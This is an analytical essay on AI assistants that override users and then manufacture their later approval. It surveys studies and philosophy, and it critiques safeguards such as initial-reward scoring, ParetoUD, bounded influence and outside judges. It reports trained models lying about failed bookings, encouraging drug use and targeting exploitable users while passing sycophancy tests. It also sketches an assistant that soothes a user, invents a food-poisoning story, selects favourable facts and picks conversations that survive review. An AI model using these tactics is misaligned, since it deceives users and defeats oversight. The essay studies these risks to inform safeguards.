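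At first the model behaved well in nearly all situations, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful ways to earn approval. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it encouraged users who said they were tempted by drugs or violence. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their personality and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained models no worse than the original.

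One of their simulations comes close to manufactured endorsement. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks the model for advice. Users who try it have a good experience, which makes them likely to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the model got better ratings from people it had first influenced. But the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to gain approval this way when the opportunity exists, but not how often it exists with real people.

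Llama-3-8B is far weaker than current models, and the newer evidence is less direct. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model predicts which of several replies is best, and developers use its scores as rewards when they train a chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the sets grew. This model had learned to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

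Newer assistants do give way to their users. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 as medical advisers. A simulated carer for a child, an older parent or a pet asked for a clinically worse option. The researchers counted only cases where the model had given appropriate advice when the carer expressed no preference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1 per cent of these cases in its first reply, and in 70.2 per cent by its fifth. The figure after five replies was about 19 per cent when the carer asked follow-up questions without pressing for anything. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way less often, with inappropriate advice in 33.9 per cent of cases when the carer pressed for the worse option.

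These results don't show that rewarding approval caused the models to give way. Giving way is also the opposite of overriding a request. Mishra and colleagues did not test a system with a separate reason to refuse, such as an assistant scored on Alice's blood results.

### Overriding someone and then winning them over

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, in which an AI refuses a person's request, changes what she wants and then gets her endorsement of the refusal. The flattering systems took the user's side from the start. The persuasive systems argued about public policy or other people's conduct, and never defended their own treatment of the user. In the hospital studies, researchers asked patients about being overridden, but doctors had overridden them, and the researchers did not randomly vary what patients heard afterwards.

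Hackenburg and colleagues provide the closest thing to a conversion rate for objectors. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders. If Alice's assistant could convert 48 per cent of the users who objected to its overrides, the chance that an endorsed override was good would fall from 80 to about 61 per cent in the earlier model, which uses invented numbers.

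That calculation is only an illustration. The 48 per cent includes people who would have changed their answer anyway, and opinions about policy may be easier to change than opinions about one's own treatment. Alice might be especially hard to persuade if the assistant is obviously defending itself. But the assistant has a whole week to persuade her and knows a great deal about her.

An experiment could measure this directly with requests that hardly matter, such as a snack order. Researchers would randomly assign the assistant to refuse or obey each user, and then either to drop the matter or to spend a week trying to persuade the user that it did the right thing. They would ask all users what they want before and after that week, and whether the assistant acted rightly. Among the users it refused, the difference in approval between those it tried to persuade and those it left alone would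 measure the effect of persuasion, apart from natural changes of mind. Responses from the users it obeyed would show whether people are just as glad to get the snack as to be refused it.

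## Which changes of mind discredit a later endorsement

If a cult brainwashes a man into thanking it, his thanks don't justify what it did to him. But parents also teach their children the values they later use to judge their upbringing, and a therapist who treats a woman's depression changes how she will look back on the therapy. Anyone who dismisses Alice's approval because her assistant produced it has to explain why we shouldn't dismiss an adult's gratitude to a childhood teacher for the same reason.

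A person's new values may not show whether their later endorsement is discredited. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), discusses people who consent because of preferences that are truly theirs and unobjectionable in themselves, such as valuing productivity above almost everything else in their own lives. If something is wrong with their consent, the problem must be how they came to have those preferences. But outside influence alone can't be the problem, since everyone's preferences are influenced from outside.

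### Chwang on brainwashing

Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to what he has done to them, and first treats this as a case of people changing their minds. A helper already needs a way to rank a person's conflicting opinions in order to answer Kasachkoff's objection about people who keep changing their minds. Chwang suggests that any acceptable ranking will put the opinion held before the brainwashing above the one held after, so brainwashing may raise no separate problem.

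But Chwang finds no ranking that works in every case. Feinberg suggests following the most voluntary decision, and Chwang responds by describing a creature who normally likes wearing his red hat. In the only five lucid minutes of his life, he decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let him wear it again. It isn't obvious that we should obey him. We also can't always prefer the earlier opinion, because a patient who has recovered from the delusion that her neighbours are poisoning her is a better judge now than before. We trust a brainwashed man's earlier opinion only because we already know that somebody brainwashed him, so we can't use the ranking to define brainwashing.

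Chwang gives another reason why the ranking isn't enough. A child raised by parents in a cult grows into their beliefs, so she has no earlier opinion to compare with her present one. The same is true of children with good parents. For these cases, Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning, which holding a man back from Mill's bridge does not do. Chwang adds, correctly, that brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand would be just as bad, so the problem isn't specific to later consent. When an AI talks to someone every day, whether that person's later endorsement counts depends mostly on which causes are legitimate, and Chwang calls this "nebulous".

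### Three cases and four tests

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Ammann on separating legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Legitimacy here concerns how someone came to have a value, so two people could come to love the same thing, one legitimately and the other not. Three cases help to test possible ways of drawing the line:

- A teacher makes a reluctant ten-year-old read a novel every week. At twenty-five she loves novels and is glad he made her.
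- Parents in a cult keep their daughter away from outsiders and teach her that outsiders are wicked. At twenty-five she is glad they did.
- Alice asks for help with her health, and her assistant soothes her worries instead. She ends up content with eating badly and approves of what it did.

Most people would trust the reader's endorsement and distrust the other two. Here are rough answers to four questions that might explain why:

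| | Teacher | Cult | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the influence bypass her reasoning? | Partly, through habit | Partly, through fear and isolation | Partly, through praise and silence |
| Would she still approve if she learned how it worked? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Did she want to change in this way? | No | No | No, she wanted the opposite |
| Can she change back? | Yes | Only at great cost | Yes, if it occurs to her |

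At face value, none of the four questions separates the teacher from both the cult and the assistant.

### Bypassing reason

Changing someone's mind by bypassing their reasoning doesn't always discredit their later endorsement. A drug that ends a patient's delusions bypasses her reasoning, but it makes her a better judge of her treatment.

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes a theory by the philosopher Alfred Mele that adds a further condition. On this theory, a person doesn't own a value if it arose in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values, and if she now can't get rid of it as a result. This doesn't apply if she arranged the bypassing herself. The reason for considering a value's history is that two people's minds could be exactly alike even though one developed his values in the ordinary way and brainwashers implanted the other's. If only one of them owns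 his values, their present minds can't explain the difference.

Mele's theory probably counts against the cult. It doesn't count against the teacher, because the reader could give up novels whenever she liked. But Alice could also start worrying about her health again, so the theory gives us no reason to distrust her approval.

### Learning how the change came about

Perhaps a person owns a value if she would accept it knowing where it came from. The philosopher John Christman proposed a version of this in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes. It has three conditions:

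1. The person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

These conditions give the right result in Alice's case. If the assistant had told her on the first day that it would praise her for being relaxed about food until she stopped worrying, she would have objected. But the ten-year-old would also have objected to a plan to make her love novels. The conditions suit adults, who already have an outlook that gives them grounds to resist.

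Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. This test works better for the reader, who can look back on her teacher's methods and still love novels. But Weimer objects that a person's answer will depend on her present mind, which the influence helped to produce. A manipulator can make a value so central to his victim's identity that she judges the rest of her life by it. The cult's daughter may learn exactly how her parents isolated her and thank them for taking such care. Alice may learn that the assistant soothed her because its training rewarded satisfaction, and say she is glad it soothed her.

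A desire can also be a person's own even if they dislike how it came about. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates what a crotchety teacher put them through.

Disclosure is more useful against influence that depends on secrecy. Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that an influence undermines autonomy if the person is necessarily unaware of it, because she hasn't decided on the resulting preferences for herself. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument doesn't establish that anything is wrong with such preferences. Whoever is right, if Alice stops approving of the refusal once she learns that the assistant made up the food poisoning, her approval was never good evidence for the refusal. But an endorsement may still be bad even if the person keeps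 it after disclosure.

Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used AI models to find conversations that had distorted a user's values. They instructed the models to look for signs such as a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position or resenting having deferred to the AI. They also required explicit evidence that the AI had caused the change or the regret. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but if an AI changes someone's values so thoroughly that she never regrets it, she will show none of these signs, and neither would the contented Alice.

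### Wanting to change

Alice's original request distinguishes her from the ten-year-old, who had never asked anyone to help her avoid becoming a reader. People often care how their preferences develop, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these attitudes "preference-change preferences". Alice's request for help to become healthier gives the assistant some licence to encourage a taste for salad, but none to make her comfortable with burgers. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, similarly argues that an advertiser may be justified in manipulating someone's desires if that person accepts or would accept it.

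But the ten-year-old didn't ask to love novels either, and few people ask in advance for the changes that matter most to them. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a dilemma for someone trying to give herself new values. If the new values continue her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If they don't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard's solution is that the person's old self can depend on the values she is trying to acquire, rather than the other way round. This explains how an adult can go to the opera because she suspects she is missing something, but the ten-year-old had no such suspicion.

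A person's wish to change must also be weighed against their other wishes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns that a weak preference about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Alice mildly wishes she were a runner, her assistant shouldn't ignore that she hates running.

Even if Alice wants to change, her later approval may not be good evidence. Suppose she had asked the assistant to stop her from worrying about food. She could hardly complain afterwards that it soothed her, but her contentment would be no sign that her diet was good for her. On the evidential reading, we should therefore give it little weight.

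### Being able to change back

Weimer argues that a value can be a person's own even if they can't give it up. Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to care any less for his children, yet neither man's commitment seems alien to him.

Addiction is different because it can impair a person's ability to respond to a change in her situation, as it does in two cases Weimer discusses. In the first, a researcher deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study its effects, then decides the experiment is too dangerous and finds she can't stop. In the second, an addict has the willpower to stop if she ever judges that she should, but the drug prevents her from thinking about it rationally. Weimer concludes that to remain in control of a value, a person must be able to recognize evidence that she should revise it, and then revise it. If Luther had seen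 reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on, and had been unable to take it in, we might begin to doubt that he still controlled his convictions.

This test is the most useful of the four because people can partly carry it out. Someone could give the reader a good essay against novels, show the cult's daughter proof that its founder was a fraud, and show Alice a bad blood result. The reader will probably think about the essay, but the daughter may be unable to consider the proof. If Alice rethinks her diet, the soothing hasn't damaged her judgement much. If she can only repeat that her relatives ate badly and lived to ninety, her approval deserves little trust.

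The test can't replace asking how a value was formed, because a value that somebody implanted overnight might still respond to evidence. Weimer means it only as an addition. Enoch looks at history differently, arguing that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous. This fits the cult case, because the parents wronged their daughter by isolating her. It is harder to apply to Alice, since whether the assistant wronged her is part of what we are trying to decide. But we don't need to consult her present feelings to say that the assistant disregarded her request.

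### The same scores with a different story

Carroll and colleagues describe Bob and Diana with the same mathematics, so an engineer cannot write the distinction into the assistant's objective using that description alone. No objective based only on it can favor both the original Bob's preferences and the energized Diana's.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the two cases. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer last month and can return to the couch whenever she likes, while Bob asked for nothing and now distrusts anyone who might correct him. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but think it would be very hard to include everything relevant. They are probably right about an assistant that people consult about everything from hobbies to politics. Even the verdict on Diana is disputable because, as they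 point out, she may be right not to want to be bothered.

Keswani and colleagues encounter this problem in their data on moral judgements. A system should give people's later answers more weight if they reflect better-formed preferences, but use methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely fluctuate. The designer therefore has to know why the answers changed, and may not be able to tell from a record of the answers.

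### Changing minds by asking questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks an AI can change people's views and leave the new views their own if it works more like a philosopher than a persuader. Suppose you believe knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you know it is noon if you read the time from a watch that correctly says noon but, unknown to you, is broken. You will probably say no and change your view of knowledge. Koralus holds that the new view is yours whether you thought of the question yourself or someone else asked it.

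Koralus explains this through "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person's judgement would survive an appropriate range of questions, including ones they haven't considered yet. For example, a customer in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought it over. Then the delivery app shows a large banner with the most popular order in his area, and he chooses that instead because he is afraid of missing out. The banner needn't say anything false, and he can still order the fish, but his new choice wouldn't survive reflection.

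By this standard, we should distrust Alice's contentment if she would lose it when someone asked her what her blood results will mean for her at sixty. The reader's love of novels should survive hard questions about them. The daughter's case is harder to judge, because the cult may have taught her an answer to every question an outsider is likely to ask.

Koralus concedes that asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy, since a manipulator can ask them too, so the AI must also aim at the truth itself. Koralus's example to follow is a good philosophy tutor, whose own opinion affects which questions come up but whose student can answer them differently and still do well. The approach therefore depends on which questions are appropriate, which Koralus says nobody can ever settle completely. An assistant could steer Alice with questions alone if it asked every evening what she enjoyed eating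 and never asked whether she was out of breath on the stairs.

### Steering with true arguments

A capable assistant could pass all four tests and still determine what Alice ends up thinking, by choosing which true arguments she hears. Suppose eight facts bear on whether Monday's refusal was good for her. Four are favourable, and each of these doubles the odds she should give to the refusal having been good. Each of the other four halves them. If she starts at even odds and hears all eight, she stays at 50 per cent. If the assistant mentions only the four favourable ones, she will reason correctly from true facts and arrive at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

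Knowing how the assistant chose the facts would help Alice. If it would have found four points in favour of almost any refusal, she has learned very little from hearing these four. But the assistant can also choose when to explain its methods, and if it waits until she has become content, her contentment may affect how she judges them.

The assistant could also easily make her want the change. It could spend a few weeks persuading her that constant worry about food is bad for her, which is partly true, until she asks for help to worry less. It could then leave every option open and show her the blood results whenever she asks, but it would already have made sure that she rarely wants to ask. Even if a bad result would still make her reconsider, she may not see one before Friday.

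An assistant that can predict conversations well could search for those that pass every test. Suppose it foresees 1,000 ways the week could go, and 50 of them pass. Alice ends up approving of the refusal in 20 of those and objecting in the other 30. Picking among the 50 at random would give her a 40 per cent chance of approving. If the assistant picks one of the 20 instead, she is certain to approve, and someone who reads the whole transcript will find nothing wrong with it.

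On the evidential reading, Alice's approval is worthless as evidence if the assistant could have found such a conversation just as easily after a bad refusal. The problem is harder to explain on the constitutive reading. Alice used her reason, knew what was happening, wanted to change and could have changed back, so by all four standards the approval is hers. A defender of that reading could add that nobody may choose a conversation for the sake of its result, but that rule would also forbid the teacher from choosing novels that he hoped the girl would love.

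The teacher might easily have failed, however, and the girl could still have hated novels after a year of reading them. That difference is one of degree, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* treats it that way. It proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and people's ability to contest what it does. It also calls for independent measures of well-being, and Alice's approval isn't one, however she came to give it.

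## Safeguards against manufactured endorsement

If an assistant can find a conversation that passes every test and still ends in Alice's approval, reviewing the conversation afterwards won't protect her. A designer can instead limit what the assistant gains by changing her, how far it may change her, or what her approval can justify. Several proposals do this by choosing whose preferences to use when scoring the assistant's actions.

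### Scoring by the person's first preferences

The final-reward objective lets an AI create its own judge, because it scores everything by the preferences the person ends up with. An obvious repair is to use the preferences she started with. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward, and it replaces θ_H with θ_0:

maximize over π: E_π [ Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

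Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories, so the AI can't raise its score by changing his preferences and doesn't try to, however long they interact. The rule would also stop the assistant that soothed Alice, provided the interaction is counted as starting when she first asked for help with her health.

The results are much worse when the starting preferences are bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first opens the app, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it will try to revive that interest, because it is still acting on his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since a person who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

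Lock-in can also stop someone from trying new things. In the cooking game, suppose the player cares only about plates and wanders to the far corner of the kitchen. The player is about to carry an onion back because it is on the way, and delivering it would give them some taste for onions. A robot that acts on the player's original tastes therefore has a reason to prevent the delivery.

Initial reward doesn't even guarantee that people stay as they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he dislikes it, and by his new preferences each further step of that life scores −10. An AI with the initial-reward objective will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even though thirty such steps would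 total −300 by his new preferences. The objective ignores that total because it ignores later preferences, which is also how it protected Bob from manipulation.

Whether the assistant should order Alice's burger depends on which date we use for her initial preferences. If they are the ones she had when she asked it to refuse unhealthy food, it should refuse Monday's burger and every later one, even if she has since thought carefully and changed her mind. If they are the ones she had on Monday evening, it should place the order.

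### Scoring by the preferences she would have had anyway

People also change without any help from an AI. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues consider scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under the no-action baseline:

maximize over π: E_π [ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would then be in cognitive state θ at step t. In the model, when Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he recovers after one step if the AI leaves him alone. An AI following the rule would therefore show him one last conspiracy theory, because he wants one at step 0, and then stop.

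The baseline rule improves on lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. With initial reward, the chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he was going to question them later. With the baseline rule, it would stop encouraging them when he would have begun to question them himself. But if he would never have questioned them without therapy, the rule gives the chatbot no reason to help him start.

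The rule also doesn't protect Derek. If nobody interferes, he remains ambitious, so his baseline preferences match his initial ones and the AI still pushes him into poetry.

Someone also has to estimate the baseline, because once Alice has used her assistant for a year, nobody can observe what she would now want if she hadn't. A company could compare her with similar people who don't use the assistant, but they may differ from her in other ways, and some will use another one.

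### Forbidding all influence

A stricter rule allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have done without the AI. Among those, the AI picks the one with the highest real-time reward. If ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through, the condition is:

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Both Bob and Derek are safe under this rule. It also covers the case that a ban on lying wouldn't cover, where a year of refusals changes Alice's tastes without any deception.

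But cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as values. If the assistant explains Alice's blood results honestly and she then thinks less of burgers, it has broken the rule. A tutor that followed the rule would be useless, because its pupils would end up exactly as they would have without it. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples the rule permits only inaction.

They consider two further objectives that avoid this problem but have others. One makes the AI consider only the present step, so it has no incentive to change anyone for future benefit. It leaves the original Bob alone, but keeps feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already likes them. It can also choose clickbait that raises a user's score now but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations later, which a system that looked further ahead would avoid.

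The other objective selects one set of preferences and scores everything by it. If a designer picks the preferences of the original Bob and the energized Diana, the AI leaves Bob alone and gets Diana off the couch, which many people would want. But the designer has then decided by hand the question that the test of later approval was meant to answer.

### Requiring every outlook to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, gives each set of preferences a veto. First, write a policy's expected total score by one fixed set of preferences θ as:

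EU_θ(π) = E_π [ Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every set of preferences the person could reach rates it at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Doing nothing always passes, so to avoid choosing it needlessly, the AI must also pick a Pareto efficient policy, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one.

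Bob's scores show how strict this is. Suppose that over H steps the AI shows him conspiracy theories n times on average, and does nothing the rest of the time. His original preferences give +10 to each step of inaction and −100 to each conspiracy theory, so the totals are:

- Inaction: 10H
- The policy: 10(H − n) − 100n = 10H − 110n

The policy does at least as well as inaction only if n = 0. Under Bob's changed preferences, the policy scores −100H + 200n and inaction scores −100H, so any number of conspiracy theories would be better than none. But the original Bob has a veto, so the AI can only do nothing. Diana's scores are the same, so the tired Diana can veto every nudge and stay on the couch.

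Here is what each rule recommends in the three stories, according to Carroll and colleagues, when Bob and Diana start with their original outlooks:

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final preferences | Show conspiracies | Push him into poetry until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Baseline preferences | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
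| No influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Every outlook agrees | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

The last rule sometimes permits action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore persuade Taylor to choose, though the rule doesn't determine which career it should recommend.

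Requiring unanimity can also permit some unattractive methods. In one example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This ranks at least as high as leaving him alone under every set of preferences, so ParetoUD allows it, although Charlie ends up more anxious and still short of his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

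The rule becomes stricter as AI systems become more persuasive. It rules out an action if Alice would object to it under any outlook an AI could give her, including outlooks that no sensible assistant would try to produce. If an assistant could talk her into valuing almost anything, she would probably object to any given action under at least one of those outlooks, and the rule would permit only inaction.

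It is also unclear what counts as inaction when someone has made a request. In the invented scores from the beginning, refusing the burger is worth −5 to Monday's Alice and +5 to Friday's, and placing the order is worth zero to both. If inaction means carrying out orders as usual, refusing has to score above zero under both sets of preferences, so Monday's Alice vetoes it. If inaction means that the software does nothing, refusing is the default and placing the order needs unanimous support, which Friday's Alice withholds. The first definition is more reasonable for an assistant that people pay to carry out requests, but a designer has to choose it.

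### Limiting dissatisfaction and influence together

Kanwal and Tran think that a rule which nearly always recommends inaction is too conservative to be useful. They accept that AI systems will influence people, and propose limits on the influence. Their reflective endorsement condition caps how dissatisfied a person may be when she looks back with her final preferences. A separate condition, bounded influence, compares her preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π_0:

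Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t] )

Here d is the distance between the two average preference states at step t. The AI must keep each distance within a maximum δ_max and the sum of the distances within a total budget B.

An invented example shows why the cap on dissatisfaction needs the limits on influence. Let Alice's concern for her health be a number between 0 and 1, which would stay at 0.8 if the assistant didn't try to change it. Suppose her dissatisfaction with a week of burgers is ten times her concern at the end of the week, and the cap is 4. Without soothing, her dissatisfaction would be 8, so the assistant can't supply the burgers. But if it soothes her for five days and lowers her concern by 0.1 each day, her concern ends at 0.3 and her dissatisfaction at 3. The week of burgers now satisfies the cap because the assistant has reduced the concern by which Alice judges it.

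If the example also has a maximum gap of 0.2 and a total budget of 0.5, the assistant has broken both limits by the third day of soothing, when the gap is 0.3 and the running total is 0.6. The limits let it lower her concern only to 0.6, which leaves her dissatisfaction at 6 and rules out the week of burgers.

The limits on influence aren't enough without the cap on dissatisfaction either. Under those limits alone, an assistant could refuse every order Alice places and make her furious, as long as it left her preferences unchanged.

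Even together, the limits don't prevent shaping in borderline cases, where a small change in the person's preferences is enough. If Alice's concern were 0.5, a single day of soothing would lower it to 0.4, which would bring her dissatisfaction down to the cap.

The formula for the maximum gap limits how far preferences can be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how fast preferences change. An assistant could therefore use up the whole 0.2 in one conversation. The total budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If one good explanation permanently moves Alice's preferences by 0.05, it will use up a budget of 0.5 in ten steps, even if the assistant does nothing after the first.

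Comparing averages creates another loophole. Suppose Alice's concern would otherwise stay at 0.5, and the assistant adopts a policy that is equally likely to make her obsessive, at 0.9, or indifferent, at 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. A designer could close this loophole by comparing the distributions of outcomes instead of their averages.

A harder problem is that the baseline may be bad. Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where a person's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man with a gambling addiction would otherwise go on gambling, an assistant that helps him lose the urge uses its budget because it moves him away from the baseline, while leaving him to gamble uses none. The limits also protect a manager's prejudice against some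 applicants like any other preference.

Kanwal and Tran allow a designer to choose a different baseline. For educational software, it might be what a human tutor would have achieved, and for the gambler, what a good addiction counsellor would have achieved. But the designer must first decide which changes a good counsellor would make. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

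They add three more conditions, which catch some of what the others miss:

- Epistemic integrity forbids an AI to increase, on average, the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This excludes the story about food poisoning. In principle it also excludes a one-sided selection of true articles, if someone can measure how far Alice's beliefs have drifted from the evidence. It doesn't apply to values, so an assistant may make her care less about her health without breaking it.
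- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Alice wants burgers and wants to be healthy, so she has such a conflict. Soothing her could satisfy this condition very well, because someone who has stopped caring about her health no longer has the conflict.
- Empowerment requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This counts against a year of refusals, after which she may be unable to imagine eating differently.

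### Permission in advance

An authorization that Alice gave last month can't be a result of Monday's refusal, so it is an attractive replacement for her approval on Friday. Psychiatry has a well-developed form of this called an advance directive, in which a patient who is well records which treatments she would accept if she later became too ill to decide. Some patients use one to bind themselves, for example by asking doctors to admit them at the first signs of mania even if they protest. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

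Prior authorization can also separate Bob from Diana, if she hired her trainer and he asked for nothing.

A psychiatric directive usually takes effect when the patient has lost the capacity to decide, which one doctor can assess and another can check. Alice is only impatient and can still decide for herself. As Dougherty argued, a present refusal overrides earlier consent outside binding contracts, so her original instruction doesn't settle what the assistant should do once she insists. But it does give the assistant a good reason to remind her of that instruction before placing the order.

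She could give the assistant more authority by setting clearer terms. Suppose she tells it not to order fast food after nine in the evening, whatever she says, but lets herself cancel the rule with a day's notice. She can still change her mind, but not at the moment she is hungriest. If the assistant refuses her at ten o'clock, it is carrying out her own decision about how to handle such evenings. The instruction in Carroll and colleagues' story covers *any* future request and has no procedure for cancelling it, so enforcing it literally would leave her no way to change her mind.

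A capable assistant can also manufacture the authorization. It could spend March persuading Alice that she needs firm rules, get her to agree to them, and then use her agreement to justify overriding her throughout April. The problem is the same as with manufactured endorsement, except that the assistant changes her preferences before it overrides her. She would have better protection if she set the terms before she began using the assistant, or discussed them with someone else. An expiry date would protect her from an old instruction that no longer suits her, though the assistant would have had more time to influence her before each renewal.

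### A judge the assistant cannot influence

If the assistant can influence Alice's verdict, a company could ask somebody else to judge, such as a friend she named at the start, a panel of other users or an outside auditor. The assistant shouldn't be able to talk to the judge, choose what the judge sees or decide which cases come up for review.

Such a judge can be useful despite knowing less about Alice than she does. In the earlier model with 100 overrides, half of them good, endorsements from Alice and the other users were right 80 per cent of the time when the assistant had not influenced them, and about 52 per cent of the time when it had. Suppose an outside judge correctly classifies 75 per cent of the good overrides and 75 per cent of the bad ones. On average, the judge approves 37.5 good overrides and 12.5 bad ones, so an approved override has a 75 per cent chance of being good. The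 judge's approval is therefore slightly less reliable than endorsements from uninfluenced users, and much more reliable than endorsements from users the assistant has influenced.

However, the judge may have different values from Alice. Dietitians, for example, might approve of nearly every refusal and chefs of none. Later endorsement was appealing partly because it let her judge the override by her own standards. Choosing a friend who knows those standards reduces the problem, but a friend who uses the same assistant every day isn't independent of it. Bob would be reasonably safe with most judges, unless the AI had already turned all his friends into conspiracy theorists.

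A company could also keep Alice as the judge but use what she said before the override, before the assistant had a chance to change her mind about it. This is initial reward again, which protects her from manipulation but ignores anything she has learned since.

### Reversible overrides

Holding Alice's order for ten minutes does less harm than blocking it, and adding a button that releases the order immediately reduces the harm further. With the button, she can correct the assistant on Monday instead of complaining on Friday. Her use of it is also better evidence of what she wants than a later survey, because the assistant has had little time to influence her. If 70 of 100 users release their orders right away, the company has a record of what they wanted that later persuasion can't change.

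Reversibility works best for a single override with small effects. Even then, a burger that arrives the next morning doesn't make up for a missed dinner. Over a year, the assistant could refuse Alice 300 times and change what she wants, even if she could have reversed each refusal. She might stop pressing the button because she had lost her taste for burgers, or because she was tired of pressing it.

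Reversibility protects a person only as long as they might want to reverse the change, as the model of Bob shows. If the AI stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his original outlook after a single step, so the change is completely reversible. But the changed Bob doesn't want to reverse it, and neither final reward nor real-time reward over several steps gives the AI a reason to.

### Barring an act from justifying itself

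A narrower rule would forbid an AI, and the company running it, from defending an act by citing an endorsement that the act produced. Bob's enthusiasm couldn't count in favour of showing him conspiracy theories, and Alice's gratitude after a year of refusals couldn't count in favour of the refusals. The rule would still allow teaching and persuasion, but they would need some other justification, which good overrides will often have. The teacher who made a reluctant child read can point to what the child gained from the books, without relying on the child's love of them.

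The rule has to define "produced" carefully. The suicidal teenager can approve of being saved only because somebody saved him, but it would be absurd to disregard his approval for that reason. The rule should disqualify an endorsement when the act changed the standards the person judges by, not merely when it made the judgement possible. Even this version would wrongly disqualify the endorsement of a patient whose treatment ended a delusion, since her new standards are better than her old ones. The rule must therefore distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and no test for doing so is fully reliable.

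A safeguard against manufactured endorsement also needs to cover later acts. Suppose the assistant refuses Alice's order in the first week, then wins her approval by soothing her, but doesn't cite that approval to defend the refusal. In the second week it refuses her again and cites her approval as prior authorization. The approval did come before the second refusal and any later ones, but the assistant manufactured it. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a record of how each authorization came about.

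If the company enforces the rule, an assistant that needs Alice's approval only to keep its permission has less reason to change her preferences. The rule doesn't deter an assistant whose training rewards approval directly, because that assistant isn't seeking approval to justify its actions.

### Training on simulated hindsight

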